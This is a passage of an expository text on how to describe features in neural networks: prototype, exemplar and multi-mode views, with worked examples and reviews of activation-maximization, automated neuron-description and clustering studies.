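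A unit with two inputs and weights of 3 and 4 has ‖w‖ = 5. Among inputs of length 1, the best is (0.6, 0.8), which gives a response of 5. The input (0.8, 0.6) gives 4.8, (0, 1) gives 4, (1, 0) gives 3 and (0.8, −0.6) gives 0. The response weakens steadily as the input turns away from the best one.

This best input determines the weights except for their overall size. With two more numbers, ‖w‖ and the bias, we can calculate the unit's response to every other input. The picture shows the rule the unit applies, so it makes sense to call the unit a template.

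The best input depends on how one limits the input. If each value had to lie between −1 and 1 instead, the best input would be (1, 1) both for weights of 3 and 4 and for weights of 1 and 9. That input would show the sign of each weight but not its size.

In deeper layers the weights apply to activations instead of pixels. The best pattern of activations is still easy to calculate, and for the cat-and-car unit it lies on the diagonal where *a* and *b* are equal. Finding an image that produces this pattern is much harder. It requires a search, and such an image may not exist.

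### Activation maximization step by step

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the search. They first considered collecting the dataset images that activate a unit most, but saw two difficulties. It is unclear how many images to keep or how to combine them, and it is hard to tell which part of an image caused the response. Their procedure builds an image instead:

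1. Fill an image with random pixel values.
2. Calculate the gradient, a list that gives, for every pixel, how fast the unit's activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter.
3. Change each pixel by a small multiple of its entry in the gradient.
4. Rescale the image to the average length of the images in the dataset, then go back to step 2 until the activation hardly rises any more.

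For a first-layer unit, the gradient equals the unit's weights no matter what the image is, so the search ends at the template. A deeper unit's gradient changes with the image, so the procedure takes many small steps. Text can't be changed gradually, the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter, so researchers who write text to activate a neuron need other ways to search.

Erhan and colleagues searched for the input that most activates a unit in two kinds of three-layer network, trained on handwritten digits and on photographic patches of 12 × 12 pixels. They started the search from nine random images, and most runs ended at roughly the same pattern with similar activations. This surprised them, because the response of a third-layer unit could easily have had many separate peaks. They also tested each unit's best pattern on the other units and found that it mostly activated the unit it was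 found for. With patches of 20 × 20 pixels, however, the search no longer settled on a single maximum. They suspected that the method had worked on the other images because those were simple.

Getting the same result from different starting points is also weaker evidence for a single template than it seems. On the cat-and-car unit, a search that begins near a pure cat and one that begins near a pure car can both end at the same mixture, even though the unit responds to two different kinds of photograph.

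### Keeping the image meaningful

In larger networks the plain search produces an image full of noise. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes this noise as a kind of optical illusion for networks, made of high-frequency patterns that activate the neuron strongly but never occur in real images. The paper links these patterns to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong. The noise seems to arise partly because many networks skip or merge neighbouring positions between layers, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

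Researchers therefore add constraints, which Olah and colleagues sort into three families. The first penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the image after each step. This removes noise but also weakens real edges. The second shifts, rotates or resizes the image slightly at random before each step. This favours larger shapes over patterns that activate the neuron only when every pixel is in exactly the right place. The third searches only among images that a separate model, trained on natural images, can produce. With such a model, *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) reported images that "look almost real". But a viewer can't easily tell which details come from the neuron and which come from the model of natural images.

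For most of their own images, Olah and colleagues ran the search for 2,560 steps. At each step they moved the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and moved it again by up to 8 pixels. They also rescaled the gradient so that fine detail no longer dominated it. They were not sure whether this only speeds up the search or also changes where it ends.

The constraints on the search affect what "the one best input" means. Without constraints, the best input is often meaningless texture. With very strong constraints, the search is much like picking the best photograph from a collection. Published images fall between these extremes, so each one reflects both the unit and a decision about which images to allow.

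### What synthesis can show that photographs can't

Olah and colleagues favor synthesizing images mainly because it separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause. Suppose a unit responds to footballs, and most photographs of footballs also contain grass. The photographs that activate the unit most will show a lot of grass, but a synthesized image should show little, because adding grass doesn't raise the activation.

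A "cause" here is anything that raises the activation, so the method also finds things the network learned to use only because they often occurred together in training. For instance, synthesized images for neurons that detect curves show small lines sticking out at right angles from the curve. Nobody has established why, but one proposal is that many curves in modern photographs have such lines, like the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face. If so, the neuron learned to respond to the lines because they often appeared with curves.

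Synthesis can also produce inputs that no dataset contains. Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) argue in *Prototype Generation* that it can therefore expose a network's mistakes even when the test images include no example of them. The cat-car mixture is a modest example of an informative input that would not be found in any collection of photographs.

### Best inputs for neurons in a mouse

A synthesized image might exploit a quirk of the network it came from. Neuroscientists can check for this by using a model of an animal's brain to build an image, then showing the image to the animal. In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) did this with five mice.

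On the first day, the researchers showed each mouse 5,100 photographs and recorded more than 2,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process what the eyes see. Overnight, they trained a network to predict each neuron's response from the photograph. They used activation maximization on the network to build a "most exciting input" for each of 150 neurons per mouse. They matched the average brightness and contrast of these images, then showed them to the mice over the following days while recording the same neurons.

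The standard view held that neurons in this area respond best to a Gabor pattern, a small patch of blurred stripes. The synthesized images looked quite different, with sharp corners, checkerboards and curved strokes. They also drove most neurons harder than the alternatives did:

| Comparison image | Neurons tested | Stronger response to synthesized image | Reliably stronger | Reliably weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
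| Best image according to a linear model | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor pattern | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best patch from 5,000 new photographs | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The whole photograph around that patch | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The photographic patches that produced the strongest responses often looked strikingly like the synthesized images, so the search had not produced meaningless texture. But in the model, only 1.6% of the photographic patches produced more than half the response that the synthesized image did, and only 0.04% produced more than three-quarters.

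This is the best evidence that activation maximization can find something real about a unit, because the test took place outside the model that produced the images. It does not show that the neurons are templates in the weighted-sum sense. Walker and colleagues also used each synthesized image as a set of weights to predict the neuron's responses to other images, and the predictions were worse than those from the linear model's image. So the synthesized image was closer to the input that the neuron responds to most strongly, but it described the rest of the neuron's behaviour less well. For a purely linear unit, a single image would do both. The team also chose neurons that responded reliably and that the models predicted well, so the sample was not random.

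### Curve detectors

If a feature is a template, its response should weaken as inputs become less like the best one. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) is a thorough test of this in an artificial network. It covers ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, each of which responds most to curves at a particular orientation. Much of the work concerns one neuron, 3b:379.

Activation maximization always produced a curve for these neurons, even when the researchers rewarded the search for varied images. They also sampled photographs from across each neuron's range of responses. The strongest activations came from curves like the synthesized one, and weaker activations came from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Photographs with activations near zero mostly showed straight lines or no curve. The most negative values, measured before ReLU replaced them with zero,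 came from curves rotated more than 45 degrees from the synthesized one.

To check this impression, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and opposing curves, without seeing the neuron's activations. The four labels matched different levels of activation well. Many of the photographs that activated the neuron strongly showed clocks, so the top examples alone might have suggested a clock detector. The team then traced which parts of each photograph had raised the activation and found that they were the curves.

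They also drew their own curves, which let them change one property at a time. Some simple drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average over the dataset. Colour and brightness made little difference, and the neurons responded to curves with a wide range of radii. Turning a curve away from a neuron's best orientation reduced the response gradually, although in places a barely visible change had a large effect. Angles produced a weaker response than curves, and the response grew as the researchers rounded the corner. A neuron that responded to any shape with the right orientation would not have shown this increase.

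Cammarata and colleagues acknowledged that curves are hard to separate from other things when the neuron fires weakly. The neuron fires in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. Because strong responses are so rare, most images labelled as curves fall among the cases where it fires weakly or not at all. The researchers attributed this partly to labelling errors, and for that reason did not report recall (the share of true curves that activate the neuron). They preferred to weight each case by the size of its activation. By that measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's output, and other inputs account for the remaining 45%.

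Later work supports the curve account, but a good template for one neuron doesn't show that every neuron has one. *Curve Circuits* (2021) explains from the network's weights how it detects curves, and presents a hand-made network that uses the same procedure. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and found that some neurons that had made no sense on their own help represent interpretable features.

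### Features as mixtures of archetypes

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply a related idea to a whole layer of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. DINOv2 divides an image into patches and represents each one by 768 numbers. They first trained an SAE with 32,000 features. Some of its properties didn't fit the usual picture of many nearly independent directions. For example, features useful for the same task pointed in similar directions, and some opposites, such as white and black shirts, lay at opposite ends of one line.

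They propose that the layer is organised around archetypes, which are extreme points in its activity. Archetypes come in groups, and a patch takes a weighted average from each of a few groups:

x = (z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …) + (y₁b₁ + y₂b₂ + …) + …

In each bracket the weights are zero or positive and add up to 1. One bracket might place a patch close to the rabbit archetype among animals, another close to brown among colours, and a third close to fluffy among textures. Attention layers in transformers do this kind of arithmetic. Each attention head gathers information from other patches by computing a weighted average, with weights that add up to 1, and the layer then adds the outputs of its heads.

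The proposal would strengthen the prototype view in one respect, by building a maximum into the representation itself. Activity along an ordinary direction can grow without limit, so a feature has a best input only because the investigator restricts the input. An archetype's weight, however, can't exceed 1. Fel and colleagues connect this with Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, in which a concept is a region and its prototype is a focal point in that region, often an extreme one. Such a prototype is closer to a feature's best input than the averages in most psychological models are.

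The evidence is still preliminary, as Fel and colleagues stress. Ten archetypes per image reproduced the activity of that image's patches with less error than the SAE did, but fitting ten points to one image is easier than building a dictionary that must serve every image. Straight lines between two patches' positions quickly left the region that real patches occupy, while paths made of short steps stayed inside it, as the hypothesis predicts. Other arrangements could produce the same results. DINOv2's training also involves matching images to sets of 128,000 learned prototypes, which may encourage this structure where other training methods would not. Different sets of archetypes can also generate exactly the same space, so a layer's activity alone isn't enough to determine which set is right.

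### When the best input is not unique or natural

The cat-and-car unit's best input is unnatural but unique. If the unit instead used only the larger of *a* and *b*, minus 0.5, it would no longer have a single best input. A clear cat, a clear car and the mixture would all give the maximum activation of 0.5, and finding one would not reveal the other two.

Olah and colleagues build several images at once and reward them for differing from one another. For a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cats, foxes and cars, this produced a separate image of each. For another neuron, the single best image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. The varied images showed that fur texture mattered more, and dataset examples confirmed this, including a spoon of similar colour and texture that activated the neuron strongly. Needing several images to describe a neuron means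 giving up the idea that it has one best input. The reward for variety can also add details unrelated to the neuron.

A later study similarly revised the conclusion drawn from the mouse experiments. Walker and colleagues had found the same image from different starting points and inferred that the neurons had few obvious invariances, meaning changes to the image that leave the response high. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), a team that overlaps with the earlier one, searched for such changes directly. For each neuron, they built 20 images that differed as much as possible while keeping at least 85% of the peak response in the model. In eight mice, they then tested 500 neurons chosen from those whose images varied most. The varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the best one.

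Some neurons had 20 nearly identical images, as a template account would predict. For many others, one part of the image had to show a fixed pattern, while the other part could show any piece of a particular texture. These neurons are better described by a template with one part left open. A single best image includes only one piece of the texture, so it can't show that other pieces would also work. Searching from many starting points had missed this because each search moves toward the strongest response and doesn't explore other images that work almost as well.

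Defenders have tried to make synthesized images that a network processes like real ones. Geirhos and colleagues had objected that synthesized images produce internal activity unlike that of natural images, and that someone can manipulate them without changing a network's decisions. Tagade and Rumbelow responded with a stricter method and tested it on 11 categories in two networks. They compared the internal activity each synthesized image produced with the average for 100 photographs of its category. In 55 of 67 layers of one network and 150 of 223 layers of the other, the synthesized image was closer to that average than individual photographs typically were.

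This answers the complaint about unusual activity, at least for the output units that stand for whole categories, the only units they tested. But averaging smooths out the peculiarities that any single photograph has, so being closer to the average is not quite the same as being natural. An image can also be accurate about a unit without being the most useful one to look at. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) found that people predicted responses better from photographs than from feature visualizations.

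Even if the best input is unique and the search finds it, it doesn't show the unit's threshold, which determines whether the unit ever responds to a real photograph. The original unit, max(0, a + b − 0.5), and another that computes max(0, a + b − 1.2) both respond most to the same cat-car mixture. The first also fires for an ordinary cat or car, while the second fires for neither, since a clear cat gives only 1 − 1.2, which is below zero. Cammarata and colleagues could call their neurons curve detectors because they had measured the weaker responses too.

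## The view that a feature is the range of inputs that activate it

Much of the evidence that curve detectors detect curves came from photographs sampled at every level of the detectors' response. In the exemplar view, such a collection is the description of the feature, and any single picture or phrase is an incomplete summary of it.

### What real inputs show

CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions, has neurons that no single picture represents well. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes one that responds to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man, to spiders, and to images of the word "spider". Activation maximization tends to blend such a neuron's subjects or omit some of them, so Goh and colleagues steered the search with a set of real images on one theme, such as faces or text. Even their synthesized pictures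 therefore depended on a collection of examples.

Real inputs also show the context in which a feature activates. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang et al., 2024) presents a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires on words such as "learning" and "off-policy" in passages about reinforcement learning, a way of training systems by reward. Someone who saw only the word "learning" would probably guess that the neuron had to do with schools.

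A random sample of activating inputs also shows how often each kind of input occurs. If a collection contains nine cat photographs that activate the cat-and-car unit for every car photograph that does, a random sample of these photographs will have roughly the same ratio. The synthesized mixture doesn't show this ratio, and neither do the top examples, which include only the inputs that activate the unit most strongly.

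### The Trump neuron

Goh and colleagues studied one CLIP neuron, which responds to Donald Trump, across its whole activation range. They divided the range into equal intervals, from the most negative activation to the most positive, and took a fixed number of images from each. Filling the extreme intervals meant checking millions of images. Nick Cammarata then sorted about 650 images into categories by hand without seeing the activations, as he had done for the curve detector. For each interval, the team calculated

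share of a category = labelled images in that category / all labelled images in the interval

More than 90% of the images that activated the neuron above 30 standard deviations from zero were related to Trump. The neuron responds strongly to him in many settings, including caricatures and effigies, and it also responds to "Make America Great Again" hats. People who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, activate it more weakly. The most negative activations came from images of musicians such as Eminem, the video game Fortnite, Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags.

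As with the curve detector, these shares give the neuron's precision at each activation level but not its recall. If a collection has 100 images above 30 standard deviations, 92 of which show Trump, and 20,000 images between 5 and 10, 3% of which show him, the weaker interval contains 600 pictures of Trump. That is more than six times as many as the stronger interval contains, despite the weaker interval's much lower precision. To test how the neuron responds to particular people, the team also searched the web for photographs of named people speaking at a microphone and measured the activations. They came to think of the neuron as a landscape of associations in which Trump is the highest peak.

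The prototype view gives this neuron the right name, but the exemplars show what a moderate activation means. Someone who knew only that the neuron detects Trump might take a moderate activation to mean a blurred or partly hidden Trump, when the image could be a clear photograph of Pence.

Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, synthesized images that activated the same neuron more strongly than any photograph did, but none of the human viewers recognised Trump in them. Viewers recognised him about 65% of the time in photographs altered with noise and similar changes. Bocini's search placed few constraints on the image, so a more constrained search might have produced a recognisable Trump.

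### Turning examples into a written description

Labelling 650 images for every neuron in a large network would take too long. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of a smaller model, GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain the procedure in *Automated Interpretability*. The researchers ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and selected the 20 that activated a given neuron most. GPT-4 received these texts with the neuron's activation on each token (a word or piece of a word) and wrote a short description. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, then read only the description and a text, and predicted the activation on each token. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 when they rise and fall exactly together and about 0 when they are unrelated.

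Suppose the description of an invented neuron is "deadlines", and the simulator reads this sentence:

| | The | essay | is | due | on | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Both rows average 2. Multiplying the two rows' differences from 2 at each token and adding the results gives 36. The squared differences sum to 48 in each row, so the correlation is 36 / √(48 × 48) = 0.75. Doubling every prediction would leave the score at 0.75, because correlation measures the pattern of activity regardless of its size.

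A neuron rarely fires on a random text, so random texts alone are a poor test. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mixture of top examples and random texts. OpenAI announced that more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but that the vast majority scored poorly and that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than people's. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 rated as well explained. Even for these, the descriptions had a precision of only 0.64, so about a third of the activations they predicted did not occur.

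Choi and colleagues improved the method and applied it to all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They collected top examples from a million chats and a large sample of web pages, separately for positive and negative activations. They gave a language model 10 to 20 of these examples, with brackets around the most active tokens, and it wrote 25 candidate descriptions. A simulator scored each candidate on 20 new top examples and 5 random texts, and the researchers kept the best one. The process cost about five cents per neuron.

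On 100 neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for those of a human expert, who could revise each one to raise its score. The simulator had been trained on machine-written descriptions, which may have raised the automated scores. Without that training, the scores were 0.38 for the automated descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested descriptions mostly on top examples, which don't represent a neuron's full behaviour, so the descriptions mainly cover the top of the range.

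Predicting every token is expensive. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), from the research group EleutherAI, uses cheaper tests. In "detection", a language model reads the description and judges whether a text activates the feature. In "fuzzing", it judges whether the tokens marked in a text are the ones that activate the feature. EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million features would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. According to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a typical pipeline for describing features now samples texts from across the activation range. *NeuronScope* (2026) still starts from strong activations, but splits its first guesses into separate parts and revises them after checking the neuron's response.

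### Scores that don't depend on the description

A high score is evidence for a description only if a wrong description would score lower. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a rule that scores well on OpenAI's data without using any description. The data list each neuron's five strongest texts first, so the rule predicts activity throughout those five and none in the rest. Over 400 neurons, it scored 0.227 on average, while GPT-4's simulator scored 0.160. GPT-4 couldn't have used this shortcut because it had not seen the order of the texts. But the comparison shows how much of the score comes from knowing which texts activate a neuron, even without knowing which words do.

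Chen recommends comparing each score with the score of the best rule that ignores the description, and with the score after shuffling the descriptions among the units. For a fairer test, Chen took 49 SAE features from a small GPT-2 model and cut new passages at random points, so that a token's position gave no clue. One of the simulators was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text.

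| Simulator and texts | Right description | Shuffled descriptions | Rule that ignores the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, OpenAI's texts | 0.160 | not tested | 0.227 |
| Jev, OpenAI's texts | 0.197 | 0.017 | 0.227 |
| Jev, new passages | 0.331 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, new passages | 0.194 | 0.019 | 0.015 |

The fall in the third column shows that both Jev and Llama used the descriptions. Llama's result on the new passages is still modest, because someone who knew only each passage's true average activation could have scored 0.166. Chen also found shortcuts in stored fuzzing data, but did not find that they changed which features ranked highest.

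Scores also depend on which examples the pipeline draws. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly drew new activating examples for the same features from the same texts. Almost none of the variation in simulation scores came from stable differences between features. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten highest-scoring in another about as much as chance would predict. Rewording the descriptions changed the scores much less than drawing new examples did. If a feature is a range of inputs, a few examples can represent that range poorly.

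### Random directions and untrained networks

Examples can also look meaningful when the unit is not. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues chose random directions in a network's layer and found that the images furthest along each one also looked coherent together.

Suppose a layer of two neurons places photographs of boats near the point (5, 1), flowers near (3, 3) and dogs near (1, 5), because earlier layers have already grouped similar pictures together. A direction with weights of 0.8 and 0.6 has an activation of about 4.6 for boats, 4.2 for flowers and 3.8 for dogs. If the groups are tight, all the top examples are boats, and the direction looks like a boat detector. Swapping the weights makes it look like a dog detector. Almost any direction will have some group that activates it most, so coherent top examples are partly a result of how the layer groups its inputs. The mistake becomes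 clear across the full range of activations, because flowers and dogs activate the supposed boat detector nearly as much as boats do.

One control is to have people judge neurons and random directions without knowing which is which. Goh and colleagues judged 76% of 50 sampled CLIP neurons to be interpretable. They also thought neurons made more sense than random directions, but described this as a qualitative impression.

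Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that were easy to describe. They began with random directions and adjusted each one to fit its own description better. In one layer, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons, according to Atkinson and Feucht. One would expect this difference if superposition has spread meaningful features across many neurons. But the procedure selects directions for their scores, so a high score can't show that the network uses them.

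A second control replaces a model's trained weights with random numbers. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this to several language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on the randomized networks and on the originals, then had a language model describe and score 100 features from each SAE. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, features from the randomized versions scored about as well as features from the trained one.

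The descriptions may still have been correct. A language model represents each token by a fixed list of numbers before its first layer. Even a network with random weights can preserve enough of that list for an SAE to find a feature that fires on one particular word, and "fires on this word" is then a true description. When Heap and colleagues gave every appearance of a token a new random list instead, scores fell almost to chance. The scoring method could therefore detect the absence of any pattern, but could not be used to determine whether a pattern came from training.

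To separate the two, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Here each p is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on one token. With base-2 logarithms, a feature that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained networks, as one would expect if features there respond to ideas that many words can express. It tended to stay low in the random networks.

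Varied exemplars alone do not show that training produced a feature, because entropy was also high in the version with new random lists, where features fired on unrelated tokens. An accurate description that covers varied inputs is better evidence. Heap and colleagues also found a clearer gap between trained and random networks in smaller models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that scores distinguished the two well in a one-layer model.

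### Which property an example displays

Even a genuine feature's examples can mislead, because every input has many properties and only some of them affect the unit. Mann (2024), in *Understanding via exemplification in XAI*, analyses this problem for image classifiers using the philosopher Catherine Elgin's theory that an example must highlight some of its properties and leave the others in the background. A paint company's sample card has a size and a weight, but customers know that only the colour matters.

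Mann imagines a beginner who wants to recognise a species of bird. If the beginner sees a photograph of an unusual specimen among other birds, they have to guess which bird to look at and which markings matter. A field guide's drawing shows a typical bird and emphasises its distinctive markings. Mann calls an example like the photograph a "sample" and reserves "exemplar" for one like the drawing. This definition of "exemplar" is stricter than the one used for features, and under it most of the examples that activate a unit most strongly are only samples.

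Choi and colleagues describe a Llama neuron whose top examples included a notice to shareholders in capital letters, a Russian passage about sets of data, a software bug report and an Italian sentence about black holes. A language model produced five descriptions from examples like these. One mentioned technical or official information and scored 0.01, and another mentioned stability and reliability and scored 0.08. The highest-scoring description, at 0.86, was a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". The examples contained these fragments, but they also had many other properties that a reader could notice.

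The pipeline's brackets around active tokens serve the same purpose as a field guide's arrows pointing to a bird's markings, and its random texts provide a contrast. But random inputs are easy to tell apart from the top examples. The football unit's top photographs, for instance, also show grass. Few random photographs contain either, so "grass" and "footballs" will score about equally well as explanations. Separating them requires a photograph of grass without a football, or of a football on a wooden floor.

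The variety of its examples gives the exemplar view a partial answer to Mann. A photograph of Spider-Man, a drawing of a spider and the printed word "spider" have little in common except their subject, so together they make the relevant property fairly clear. A field guide's drawing is clearer because it leaves out such variety, but the artist must already know which markings matter. A researcher studying an unfamiliar unit doesn't have that knowledge and has to begin with samples.

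Mann adds that a reader must know how many cases an example represents. A picture of a red-breasted robin could represent all robins, typical robins or a small minority, and the reader can't tell which without knowing how the picture was chosen. Twenty top examples and twenty random activating inputs may look alike, but only the random ones support a conclusion about what usually activates the unit.

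### What the collection lacks

No method of choosing examples can find an input that isn't in the collection. If a kind of input makes up a fraction f of all texts, the chance that N randomly chosen texts include none of it is

(1 − f)^N ≈ exp(−f × N)

If a kind of input occurs once in 100,000 texts, a collection of 50,000 texts has a 61% chance of not including it. Even if the collection includes one such text, it has to activate the neuron more than nearly all the others to reach the top 20. Missing such an input matters most when someone monitoring a system needs to catch it.

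Goh and colleagues encountered a mild version of this problem with the Trump neuron. Images about Black and gay rights seemed to produce strong negative activations, but the labelled set contained only four such images. The team searched the web for "black rights" and "gay rights" and tested the first ten images for each. Most produced activations about 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero, which confirmed the pattern. The team knew what to search for only because they had seen the original four images.

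Automated systems can now create such tests. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, a language-model agent that studies units in image networks. It starts with a unit's top examples, proposes an explanation, and tests that explanation on pictures it makes or edits with an image generator. For the football unit, it could remove the grass and measure the activation again. An agent like this can test inputs outside the collection, but only those it proposes.

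## The view that a feature has a few separate modes

One view, between the prototype and exemplar accounts, is that a short list of modes is the right description of a feature. A mode is a group of the feature's activations that share a cause or a use in the network. For example, a great many photographs can activate the cat-and-car unit, but two modes, cat faces and car fronts, describe them well. SUSTAIN, a similar model in psychology, stores a few cluster averages instead of one average or every member.

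This view could be wrong, because a unit's activations might not fall into a few distinct groups. Its supporters need a way to sort activations into groups and a reason for choosing a particular number of them.

### Grouping inputs by what they show

An output neuron that recognises grocery stores has to respond both to rows of vegetables and to a shopfront seen from the car park. Ordinary activation maximization tends to mix the two. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, built a separate image for each kind of input, which they called a facet:

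1. Take the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a category and record the 4,096 activations that each one produces in a late layer.
2. Compress each list of activations to two numbers, so that photographs the network treats alike lie close together on a map.
3. Divide the map into *k* groups with k-means. This method places *k* centres, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle.
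4. Average the 15 photographs nearest to each centre, and start activation maximization from this blurred image instead of from random pixels.

With *k* set to 10, the images for the grocery-store neuron showed produce in various colours, a scene with a cashier, and a shopfront. Those for the bell-pepper neuron showed separate red, yellow and green peppers. When the researchers started the search from a blend of two photographs, it usually moved to one facet or the other rather than producing a hybrid.

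Nguyen and colleagues also applied the method to neurons inside the network, using the 1,000 images that activated each one most. The facets hardly differed in the first two layers but became increasingly varied from the third layer on. One neuron's image seemed to combine a turtle with a scuba diver, and its top 15 photographs also included whales and sharks. A larger *k* might have separated these animals and divers, or the neuron might instead respond to "something underwater". Two other methods, which trace an activation back to the pixels responsible, didn't show which explanation was right. The researchers had chosen *k* by hand, and they called the true number of facets an open question.

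Kopf and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to language models in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*. For each unit, they took 1,000 texts spread across the top 1% of its activations. A language model converted each text into numbers that represent its meaning, and k-means sorted the texts into five groups. Another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, described each group from its 20 strongest texts. OpenAI had earlier labelled one neuron in GPT-2 XL "possibly monosemantic", meaning that it seemed to have a single meaning. The new descriptions of that neuron included quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

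To score a description, the researchers generated new texts that fitted it. The score is the chance that one of these texts activates the neuron more than a control text does, so a useless description scores about 0.5. These are the results for GPT-2 XL:

| Descriptions | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the neuron's own groups | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Borrowed at random from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

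The older method of Bills and colleagues, which gives each neuron one description, scored 0.64, no better than the best of five borrowed descriptions. Having five attempts therefore raises a method's score considerably. The best of the neuron's own descriptions still did much better than the best borrowed one, which is evidence that the groups captured something real. But the average of the five was about the same as the score for a single description. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best description scored 0.71 and the average was 0.52. If most neurons had five modes, most of the five descriptions should score well. The gap suggests that many neurons have one or two good descriptions and several that match little.

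The method also can't count modes, because it uses five groups for every neuron. Kopf and colleagues instead measured how similar the five descriptions were. For one neuron, nearly all five mentioned units of time, which suggests that the method split a single mode into five groups.

### Grouping activations by their causes

Two photographs can look different to a person and still activate a neuron for the same reason, so Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues grouped activations by their causes in *PURE* (2024). They proposed that a neuron becomes polysemantic when it belongs to several circuits, each a set of connected neurons that performs one task. If so, it should be possible to tell which circuit is active from the neurons in the layer below.

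A lower neuron's contribution to a weighted sum is its activation multiplied by its weight. For the cat-and-car unit, both weights are 1, so the two contributions are simply *a* and *b*. Suppose we scale each pair of contributions to length 1, so that only their proportions matter:

| Input | Contributions | After scaling | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat face | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
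| Cat face, partly hidden | (0.7, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.2 |
| Clear car front | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.5 |
| Cat-car mixture | (1, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.5 |

Grouping the images by their scaled contributions puts the partly hidden cat with the clear cat, even though the partly hidden cat activates the unit less than half as strongly. The clear car is in a separate group, and the mixture falls halfway between the two groups. Grouping by activation alone would have put the clear cat with the clear car.

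Dreyer and colleagues studied the second-to-last layer of several image networks. For each neuron, they computed the contributions behind its activation on the 100 images that activated it most, and divided these into two groups with k-means. They treated each group as a "virtual neuron" and assigned new images to the group with the closer centre. One neuron's groups were lipstick and wild boar, and another's were printed letters and orcas. In a network with 2,048 neurons in that layer, splitting made a large difference for only a few hundred.

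They checked the groups by using CLIP to measure how similar the images looked. Images grouped by contributions were more alike within each group, and more different between groups, than images grouped by all the activations in the neuron's own layer. Those activations reflect everything in a photograph, so an aeroplane or a boat changes them even if it has no effect on the neuron being studied, such as one that responds to vegetation on the horizon.

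The virtual neurons exist only as a way of sorting images, so nobody can switch one off. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, went a step further by replacing a neuron in an image network with real subunits. They divide each incoming weight among the subunits so that the parts add up to the original, and they divide the bias in the same way. For the cat-and-car unit, the result is

cat subunit = a − 0.25

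car subunit = b − 0.25

A clear cat gives 0.75 in the first subunit and −0.25 in the second. These add up to 0.5, the same as before, and the total matches the original weighted sum for every input. The network therefore behaves the same way, but a researcher can now change its response to one mode. Bağcı and colleagues used such subunits to steer LLaVA-OneVision, a model that works with images and text.

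### Modes in a large language model

In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire published the fullest case for modes in a language model, as a companion to Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model. Many of the neurons in this kind of model belong to groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few experts.

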